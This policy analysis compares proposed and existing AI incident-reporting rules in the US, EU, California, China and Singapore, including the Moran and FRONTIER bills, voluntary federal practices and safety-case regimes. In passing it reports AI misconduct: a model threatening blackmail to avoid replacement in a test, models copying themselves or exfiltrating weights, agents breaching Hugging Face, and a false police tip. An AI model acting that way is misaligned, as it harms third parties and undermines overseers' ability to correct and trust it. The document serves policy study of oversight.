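The federal government briefly required developers to report test results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies working on models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. The order mentioned tests for help with biological weapons, discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so it covered dangerous capabilities before a model was released or had caused harm. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

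### The Moran bill

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a broader duty in June 2026. His office, in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, argued that the United States has had no clear and formal mechanism for learning when something goes wrong with advanced AI. The bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make developers of designated models report the following to the Secretary of Commerce:

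- behaviour indicating that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access
- unauthorised access to weights, theft of them, or an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, as well as a model's own apparent attempts to move its weights outside a testing environment
- capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure, at a level that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety
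- capabilities that could give people substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, at a similar level of risk
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for security or safety
- near misses in which one of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it

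The Secretary could add other items by rule. The developer would have to report within seven days of when it knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity has occurred. This wording suits events better than capabilities, since a capability does not "occur" on a particular day. For a capability, the seven days would presumably run from the test result that convinced the developer.

If Marram were designated under this bill, its developer would have to report the virus result within a week, in May. The AI Office received it only in September. The near-miss provision would also cover the waterworks attack that failed because staff had unplugged a pump controller. It would not cover an attack that the developer's own filter stopped, because the bill counts only cases where harm was avoided for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards.

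The bill is also stricter than California's SB 53 about bad behaviour that appears in tests. A developer could leave such behaviour unreported only if three things were true: an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production deployment, and the behaviour did not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. If a model deceived its overseers in a test designed to elicit deception, and the developer believed it would do the same in deployment, the developer would have to report the result, which SB 53 exempts.

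None of this would apply until the Secretary designated the models and developers covered. The bill allows 180 days after enactment for that. It doesn't specify how much computation would bring a model under the rules. The Secretary would set thresholds based on capability or other criteria, giving particular weight to whether a model can do, or poses a significant risk of, the things on the list. The department would therefore need to know a fair amount about a model's capabilities before it could require the developer to report them.

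The Secretary would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If the developer took its full seven days to report, these lawmakers could learn of the danger nine days after the developer did, but the bill would direct the Secretary to require faster reporting in such cases.

The bill restricts how government and litigants can use the reports against the developer that filed them. It also sets civil penalties of up to $2 million and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. According to LegiScan's legislative tracking entry, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Moran introduced the bill on 25 June as H.R. 9477, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The entry lists no other sponsor and no amendments.

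### Two federal proposals based on the state laws

The draft Great American AI Act is closer to state law than the Moran bill is. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes its incident reporting requirements as similar to those of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would become a separate body with $100 million a year and administer the requirements. Developers would have 15 days to report, as in California, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Moran bill allows about half as long. More importantly, a duty modelled on the state laws would leave out most of Moran's list, including the capabilities.

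Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. The bill uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the words about death and bodily injury from the first and third. Unauthorised access to weights and loss of control would therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt, as would deception of the developer. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, or within 24 hours of discovering one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

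The bill does not define "loss of control", so removing the words that require injury would leave developers with less guidance on whether a model that ignored one instruction for ten seconds had been out of control.

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more information about capabilities than SB 53 does, though neither makes a dangerous capability reportable as an incident. Developers would publish transparency reports containing their risk assessment results, and if they redacted anything, they would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also send summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The bill is pending in the House as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

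The table compares the incident duties in these laws and proposals.

| Rule | Status | Reportable without harm | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Bill | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights and some near misses | 7 days |
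| Great American AI Act | Draft | Similar to the state laws | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception as in SB 53 | 72 hours |

A federal rule could also change what developers must report to the states. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's own incident reporting duty, if the federal standards for reporting are substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the federal reports.

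### Voluntary reporting to federal agencies

In October 2026, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure from developers. Such a demand is binding on a company only to the extent that a statute supports it, and a month earlier Merken and Scarcella had found no broad statutory duty to disclose.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov explains.

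The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies, controls and measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried an imminent risk of one, or a risk that someone could reasonably have foreseen. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green give both definitions in an analysis in the National Law Review.

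An event can be a control incident without causing harm or even involving deception. The unreleased model that copied itself to a machine it had not been assigned would very likely qualify. In California, the same event would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer and shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe, or if someone had been killed or injured. A near miss could be a run in which an agent obtains a password it should not have, but the run ends before it can log in.

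The word "uninstructed" excludes a lot. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agent's action counts as instructed. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this exclusion leaves a blind spot for organisations that agents might harm. His company sells security services, but the gap he describes follows from the definition. The definition also leaves out dangerous knowledge, because a model that explains how to grow a virus when a tester asks is following the tester's instructions.

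The last three practices cover reporting. First, the operator should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and give their response teams timelines and transcripts. Next, it should meet its legal reporting duties, such as cybersecurity reporting to CISA, and then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, and on any system it broke into. Finally, the operator should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

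CISA said the guidance is meant particularly for advanced agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards. EU law gives the AI Office the least information in this period before deployment. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, which could give companies a reason to follow them even if no statute requires it. California or New York would find it harder to accept the practices as a substitute for state reporting, since a company can decline to share anything with NIST or the NSA beyond what other laws require.

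NIST may expand this guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, after a May workshop with more than 400 participants, the agency planned to examine what AI-specific reporting and information sharing require. It is also considering separate guidance on misuse and malfunctions that cause harm without a security breach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that participants recommended common reporting formats, which would make it easier to compare incidents at different companies.

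### Other countries

Rules elsewhere are often less definite. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found only three provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have both, at least for large developers. A company can say that it is still investigating if the rule sets no deadline, and it loses little by not reporting if there is no consequence.

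China, which the mapping did not cover, requires some reporting before anyone is injured, but mainly about content. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers of services to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Separate measures, in force since November 2025, require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported within hours. Neither set of rules clearly covers a private test showing that an unreleased model could help to make a weapon.

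## The view that mandatory reports should wait for harm

In the summer of 2025, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to report when a model first reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk set in the developer's own safety protocol. This was one of five kinds of critical safety incident in the draft, which the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, quoted in a letter to the legislature opposing the bill on 21 August. By September, the bill no longer included this trigger.

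The table compares the August draft with the July and September versions. The July text comes from *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the September text comes from the committee's updated *SB 53* analysis (2025). All three versions also covered harm from a catastrophic risk.

| Event | July 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
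|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or loss of money or property | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or loss of property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test for it | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
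| Reaching the developer's own danger threshold | Not listed | Reportable | Not listed |

According to the Assembly committee, the bill's backers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", partly by covering some kinds of incident only when they "actually result in harm". Some of the opposition had little to do with how the bill defined incidents. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies saw even a reporting mandate as a first step towards more burdensome rules.

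The most careful defence of this approach came later, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026. The Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has a policy against lobbying, and the brief takes no position on any bill.

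The Forum separates incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reports go one way, from a company to an authority, when a specific event meets a legal definition. Companies share information continuously and in several directions because they expect to learn something in return. The Forum accepts that near misses and other "precursor events" can matter for safety, but argues that voluntary channels are "generally better suited to surfacing and analyzing them". It also warns that making the criteria for mandatory reports too broad could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

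The Forum wants definitions tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories", which would not limit mandatory reports to cases where harm has occurred. It could perhaps accept a duty to report stolen weights before anyone has used them. California's final text sets a stricter condition for reporting.

### The case for waiting

Harm usually leaves evidence outside the company. When the invented model Marram helped a poisoner, the victim's body was evidence, so a regulator could later check whether the provider had reported the death. The virus result is more open to interpretation, because whether a model "can guide a novice" depends on which novice, how many attempts the testers allowed and who marked the answers. Two honest companies could reach different conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if companies must interpret open-ended criteria themselves, their reports will be inconsistent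 and hard to compare.

Waiting for harm does not remove all of this uncertainty. Someone still has to trace the harm to a model, and the Business Software Alliance complained that even the trigger "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk," which is now law, was unclear.

Unclear definitions matter more when a company can be fined for misreading them. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. The Business Software Alliance gave the example of an employee who briefly gets access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. Under the August draft, the company would have had to report that access.

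The example does show that the August draft was too broad. But legislators could have excluded accidental access in which nobody copied or changed anything, instead of requiring death or injury.

The Alliance's objection to the capability trigger is weaker. The Alliance argued that the bill's definitions gave developers no measurable threshold, since a model might "assist in" a cyberattack in many trivial ways. However, the trigger referred to thresholds in the developer's own protocol, so a company that had written a measurable threshold would know when its model crossed it. The greater danger was that a company would set its threshold so high that it never had to report.

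Early findings are also often wrong. Suppose an AI agent appears to have broken out of its isolated test environment, and two weeks later an engineer discovers that a colleague had left the network connection open. A company that reported on the first day would have raised a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished investigation lead to "premature and unreliable reports" or put unrealistic burdens on companies. The Business Software Alliance adds that writing the report may take up the time of the people who should be fixing the problem.

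Most of this is an argument for staged reports. A company may not understand a death within 15 days either, and SB 53 lets it amend its report later. Early findings differ in that many will turn out to be nothing, and a regulator who receives hundreds of them may miss the one that matters. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress to favour signal over volume (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

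Some opponents of regulation have gone further and treated the absence of harm as a reason to do nothing. In 2024 a coalition opposing SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a model of the kind it covered to cause mass casualties (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). This is a poor argument about disasters that are rare but very large. The Forum does not rely on it, and Meserole told Congress that the threat from models' cyber capabilities was real and that criminals and state-linked groups were already using them.

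Reports can also be dangerous to hold. A full account of how Marram's filter failed would include the phrase that defeats it, and anyone who broke into the regulator's files could use it. CCIA Europe (2024) objected that a draft of the EU Code would "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". In California, the three associations said of SB 53's summaries on internal use: "Without ironclad safeguards, these transparency requirements could unintentionally make us less safe." The bill requires the state to share these reports only with staff who need them, but this helps only if the state can keep intruders out.

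This risk exists wherever the details are stored. The Forum's members exchange collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), which a thief would also value. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking for less detail. It can learn that a filter for virus questions failed, how long the failure lasted, and what replaced the filter, without receiving the phrase that got past it.

The Frontier Model Forum's last argument is that companies will tell one another less if they fear that sharing information will bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. If warning a rival about a new jailbreak started a reporting deadline, an engineer would first have to ask her company's lawyers, who might tell her to wait. The Forum therefore wants legislators to ensure that taking part in a sharing scheme does not trigger a duty to report.

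A legislature could accept that point and still require early reports. If the duty arose when the company made the finding, the company would have to report it whether or not the engineer called her rival. But after a call, the rival could testify that her company knew, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against calling.

### How the voluntary channels work

All the Forum's members have signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, sets out three categories:

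- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information on who might attack and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act autonomously

The agreement therefore covers dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, two of the main kinds of unrealised risk. Near misses have no category of their own, though some would probably fit under one of the three. Companies may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

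Telling other Forum members about a failure can be faster and more useful than reporting it to a regulator. If Marram's provider belonged to the Forum, it could tell the other members about the hobbyist's phrase the day it learned of it, and they could test their own filters that afternoon. The AI Office, which has no filters to repair, learned of the failure seven weeks later.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agreement works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the material to develop guidance on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief describes the first year's results as promising. Neither document states how often members shared information or whether any of them disclosed a dangerous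 capability before release. According to the brief, more updates would follow over the next few months, but the Forum's *Publications* page had listed none by September.

The best-documented use of the channel also protects the members' revenue. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect rivals who train cheap imitations on their models' answers (carried by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Such copying is also a safety problem, because the imitation may lack the original's safeguards, but every company that shares information about it stands to gain. A company has less reason to tell competitors that it caught its own model deceiving its testers.

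Regulators are not part of the agreement. The Forum plans to extend sharing to other AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments. For now, governments depend on what each developer chooses to tell them. Meserole noted that many developers already have voluntary channels with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recommended strengthening these rather than creating new institutions. He also asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer.

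A newer proposal would include many more organisations. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organisations published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Under the draft, near misses as well as incidents could be reported confidentially, affected organisations would be told promptly, and no single vendor would control the exchange. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expected near misses to be the most valuable part, because the news never covers an agent that tests a boundary and fails to get past it.

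Developers also publish findings, some of them unflattering, in system cards, which are safety reports on individual models. In the card for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic described an experiment that gave a model information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model's responses indicated that it would blackmail him. A duty to report only actual harm would not have required Anthropic to disclose this. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised model behaviour in September 2026 and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

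### What outsiders cannot see

A company can stop volunteering information whenever disclosure hurts the company. Anthropic, itself a member of the Forum, made this point in its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reproduced. It warned that without the law, competition might lead developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that publishes the blackmail result gets the headlines and looks less safe than a rival that leaves out a similar result.

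Readers of a system card also cannot tell why it omits something. If three companies' cards do not mention viruses, one company may have tested for the danger and found nothing, another may not have tested, and the third may have found something and left it out. The committee noted that these documents "vary widely in detail and depth" and can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. Large frontier developers can now use a system card to publish the risk summaries that SB 53 requires, but they still write the summaries themselves.

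In November 2025, before those duties applied, the Future of Life Institute compared what companies had made public with the incident reporting commitments in the EU Code. It found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and said the details of how the Forum's agreement was implemented were unclear. Companies may have had more in place than they had made public. OpenAI, for example, told the Institute that it had formal incident response plans.

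The Institute also looked for promises to warn governments about dangerous models. Anthropic had committed to notify a US government entity if a model needed protections above the second level of Anthropic's scale. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if it judged that a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The Institute found no such commitment at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind's wording would probably not have covered Marram, because Marram's provider believed that its filter had dealt with the risk.

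Companies have since made further promises. In September 2026, six signed a White House accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. In November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed a call from Paris for better incident reporting and promised to share information about known risks. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

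A legislature could accept the Forum's distinction between reporting and sharing and still learn of risks early by requiring incident reports only for harm, along with regular risk assessments. The EU's Model Reports and California's summaries on internal use both provide such assessments. Industry groups have objected to these too. The three associations called California's quarterly schedule unnecessary, and CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the final EU Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". If a legislature conceded all of these points, its regulator would receive only voluntary disclosures from companies until harm occurred.

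## The view that providers must disclose dangerous capabilities and near misses

Supporters of a broader duty do not want regulators to depend on what companies volunteer. Their argument starts from what a provider knows and others do not, and it has five steps:

1. The provider holds the model, the test results and the logs, so it usually has the first evidence of a danger.
2. Some dangers leave no trace outside the company until they cause harm.
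3. The first harm could be so severe that a regulator would get no second chance to learn from it.
4. Companies will not reliably volunteer bad news that nobody else has.
5. The law should therefore place the duty on the provider, starting when the provider learns of the danger, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, was attacked in July 2026. It detected the breach itself and said that an autonomous agent had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident showed the need for better information sharing requirements.

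Critics reject different parts of the argument. The coalition against California's SB 1047 regarded the catastrophe as theoretical. The Frontier Model Forum takes the risks seriously but expects voluntary channels to reveal more near misses than a broad duty would. The Business Software Alliance doubted that a law could define a reportable capability clearly. People who favour outside testing accept that the provider holds the model, but doubt that it will look hard enough to find the danger. A duty that begins when the provider learns of a danger would not apply if the provider never looked for one.

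Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has argued that some of the evidence is outside the company. He proposed a small international pilot for incident reporting in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Wong said that information about the safety of frontier models currently comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter serious failures and near misses, which may not trigger any existing reporting duty. Users do see many near misses after release, such as a wrong hospital order that a nurse sends back. But customers cannot see tests of unreleased models, so the argument for requiring developers to disclose is strongest for dangerous capabilities found in testing and for models used only inside the company.

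### What companies would report, and to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers could report and who should receive it. The idea has some support inside the industry. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which employed two of the co-authors.

| Information | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Details of the most advanced systems, current and upcoming training runs, and present and expected uses | Government only |
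| Results of safety tests before and after release, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |
| Safeguards and risk management, including cases where procedures failed or the company did not adopt them | Government, other participating developers and independent experts |

Government needs this information because it can respond in ways a company cannot. For example, if a developer reported a new biological capability, national security officials could propose further tests or new rules. Other developers could use the same report to revise their safety thresholds and emergency plans.

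To protect the information, Kolt and colleagues would give different recipients different details, an approach they call "differential disclosure". If a model helped someone attack a bank, rival developers would learn how the person had misused the model, but not how its developer had designed or trained it. A developer could tell only some government bodies about a dangerous capability. Rivals and outside experts might receive certain reports without the developer's name, while government would normally see it. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to take part.

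Under the proposal, developers could begin reporting voluntarily, perhaps by paying a deposit that they would gradually get back for taking part in good faith. If a legislature made reporting compulsory, Kolt and colleagues would add protection from legal liability arising from the reports, money for the agencies that receive them, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Their list would need to be more precise before it could become law. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include "indications of the ability to engage in long-term planning", which an assistant that organises a conference might show. They also do not specify when a developer should report.

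*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. These aims can conflict. A candid report, Hoefer notes, may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor. A wider duty would require companies to write more of these reports. Legal protection for reports would help, but a company should not be able to keep damaging facts out of court by reporting them. A statute could exclude the report itself and still let a plaintiff prove the same facts from other evidence.

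*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index, also assesses governments on whether their reporting rules explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks, separately from whether a legal duty to report exists at all. How far mandatory reporting should extend remains unsettled, and Sidhu and colleagues list it among their open problems.

### Safety cases and a duty to report when they weaken

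A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a general claim, divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with evidence. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) bases a legally mandated reporting regime on a version of this document called a "national security case", which the provider would write before releasing a frontier model to the public.

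In one example, the general claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. One narrower claim is that it cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. The provider would support this claim with evidence such as test results. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in the case, so it need not involve harm.

The regime has three phases:

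- **Preparation.** The provider writes the case, which determines in advance what will count as an incident.
- **Rapid response.** The provider notifies a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency can coordinate emergency containment.
- **Hardening defences.** The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and its documentation. It can then require all relevant providers to improve their safety and security, including those that had no incident.

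Ortega took these elements from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and research with dangerous biological agents, choosing sectors where the worst event could kill thousands of people within months. For nuclear power, a 1975 report put the upper bound at 3,000 deaths soon after an accident. The incident rules in these sectors have clear criteria and cover near misses or early signs of harm. In Ortega's view, AI systems on the market in March 2025 did not appear to pose threats on this scale, but their dangerous capabilities were growing quickly.

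The regime would have sped up one of the reports on the invented model Marram. Its provider's case would have included a claim that the virus filter worked. When the hobbyist defeated the filter, the provider would have had 24 hours to tell the agency, instead of the seven weeks it took under the EU Code.

A regulator also learns more from a safety case than from a bare report of a capability. A report that a model can guide a novice through growing a virus leaves out who can use the model, whether a filter blocks the answers, and how well the filter resists attack. A convincing safety case has to cover all three. The justification in an EU Model Report serves some of the same purpose, but the signatory must update it only if something has "materially undermined" it. Ortega's word "weakens" is much broader. If academics published a new method of evading filters, it might slightly weaken the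 case for every filtered model on the market, and every provider would have a day to report the same article. Adding "materially" would prevent this, though it would give providers more discretion.

The provider also writes the case, so it decides which claims the case makes. If a case never mentions attacks on water systems, evidence that the model can carry them out might not weaken any of those claims. A regulator could prevent this by listing the threats that every case must address, but Ortega leaves the choice of threats to later research.

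The duty to notify starts only after public release. Marram's provider would not have had to report the virus result in May as an incident, and it would not have needed a case if it had kept the model for its own research. Ortega notes that providers could in principle also write cases for internal use, and that customers and companies building on a model may need their own way to report incidents.

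*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes requiring safety cases earlier, before developers move to each new stage. The proposal concerns a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all cognitive areas. The project's technical teams would report to its own leaders. A private company has more to lose from reporting bad news to a regulator, but the same reason for starting early applies, since some risks arise before release.

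### Three designs for an early report

A law could require providers to report on a fixed schedule, after a particular finding, or before a model is expected to cross a threshold. The following example compares these designs using an invented model called Sedge.

Every four weeks during training, Sedge's developer tests how often the model, working alone, can break into the control network of a mock electricity company. The developer regards a success rate of 50% as unacceptable without much stronger security. The results in 2027 are 4% on 1 March, 8% on 29 March, 16% on 26 April, 32% on 24 May and 64% on 21 June. The rate doubles every four weeks, so Sedge passes 50% on about 11 June, between two tests.

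If the law set the reporting threshold at 10%, the 16% result on 26 April would be the first to exceed it. The table shows when a regulator would learn of the danger if the developer used all the time allowed.

| Design | Rule | Date of report | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled risk report | Report all results at the end of each quarter | 30 June | Sedge has gone from 16% to 64%, and passed 50% nearly three weeks ago |
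| Notice of a finding | Report within seven days of a result of 10% or more | 3 May | Sedge has reached 16% |
| Advance notice | Report within seven days of forecasting that the model will reach 50% within 90 days | 5 April | Sedge is at 8% and will probably reach 50% in about ten weeks |

The scheduled report is the slowest here, but it arrives even when the developer thinks nothing is wrong. The previous one, due on 31 March, would have contained the 4% and 8% results, from which an alert official could have made the same forecast as the developer. California's summaries on internal use and the EU Code's six-monthly updates follow this design.

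A notice is faster, as long as the developer recognises what it has found. Hoefer describes a case in which one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. A seven-day deadline starting from discovery would not have shortened that two-month delay. The Moran bill sets such a deadline for dangerous capabilities and lets developers send an initial report and add to it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

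A duty to give notice also needs a list of the capabilities it covers and tests that can detect them. The 2023 federal order lacked both. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even while the order was in effect, companies never had to run specific evaluations or report when particular capabilities emerged.

Advance notice gives the regulator the most time but depends on a forecast. If Sedge had stopped improving at 16%, officials would have prepared for a danger that did not arise. If it had jumped from 4% to 64% between two tests, they would have had no warning. The EU's notification during training avoids most of this problem because it is based on computation, which is easier to predict than capabilities. A model's capabilities can surprise even its developers.

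Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance. They would also report each time "effective compute", a measure of computation that accounts for more efficient algorithms, had grown by a set amount. This last trigger would catch a burst of training that began just after a quarterly report. For a private provider, the combination seems better than any single design, since a scheduled report can reveal a finding the provider failed to recognise, and a notice can arrive between scheduled reports.

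### Why the reporting level should be lower than the danger level

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a capability should become reportable well before it makes the risk unacceptable. If the law had required notice only at 50%, Sedge's first reportable result would have been the 64% on 21 June. The developer could have filed its notice on 28 June, 17 days after the model passed the danger level. With a reporting level of 10%, the notice arrives 39 days before the model reaches the danger level.

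How much warning a regulator can count on also depends on how often the developer tests. If progress is steady, the minimum warning is:

D × log₂(U / R) − T − F

D is the number of days the success rate takes to double, U is the unacceptable level, and R is the reporting level, so the first term is the number of days the success rate takes to rise from R to U. T is the number of days between tests. The formula subtracts all of T because the model may pass the reporting level just after a test, and the developer would not find out until the next one. F is the number of days allowed for filing the notice. For Sedge, D and T are both 28, F is 7, and U is 50%.

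| Reporting level | Time from there to 50% | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 days | 30 days |
| 25% | 28 days | None: the notice could be 7 days late |
| 50% | None | None: the notice could be 35 days late |

A reporting level of half the danger level does not guarantee any warning for a model that improves this fast. Testing every two weeks would give seven days' warning instead of a seven-day delay. Companies have set very different testing intervals. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that, under their safety frameworks, OpenAI was to test at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A single reporting level would therefore give less warning about some companies' models than about others'.

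Test results are also uncertain. A model that succeeds half the time on average has about a one in six chance of succeeding in three or fewer of ten attempts. A score of 30% could therefore come from a model that has already reached the danger level.

The drawback of a low reporting level is that regulators will hear about many models that never become dangerous. They can limit this burden by asking for little at first. A notice at 10% could contain the score, a description of the test and the date of the next one, and the provider would submit a full risk assessment only if the score kept rising.

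### Reports that contain dangerous information

Kolt and colleagues share the industry's concern that criminals could obtain these reports, and add that the intended recipients could misuse them. Under their proposal, developers might report, for example, evidence that a model can explain how to acquire or make a pandemic pathogen, and the recipients would include rival developers and outside experts as well as government.

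Most of those recipients do not need the explanation itself. Under differential disclosure, the report on Marram's virus result might be divided like this:

| Recipient | What it might receive |
|---|---|
| Government biosecurity specialists | The test questions and the model's answers |
| The AI regulator | The score, the test method, the state of the safeguards and the release plan |
| Other developers | The kind of test that revealed the capability, and which safeguards worked |
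| The public | The fact that a model passed the reporting level for biology, once its safeguards are in place |

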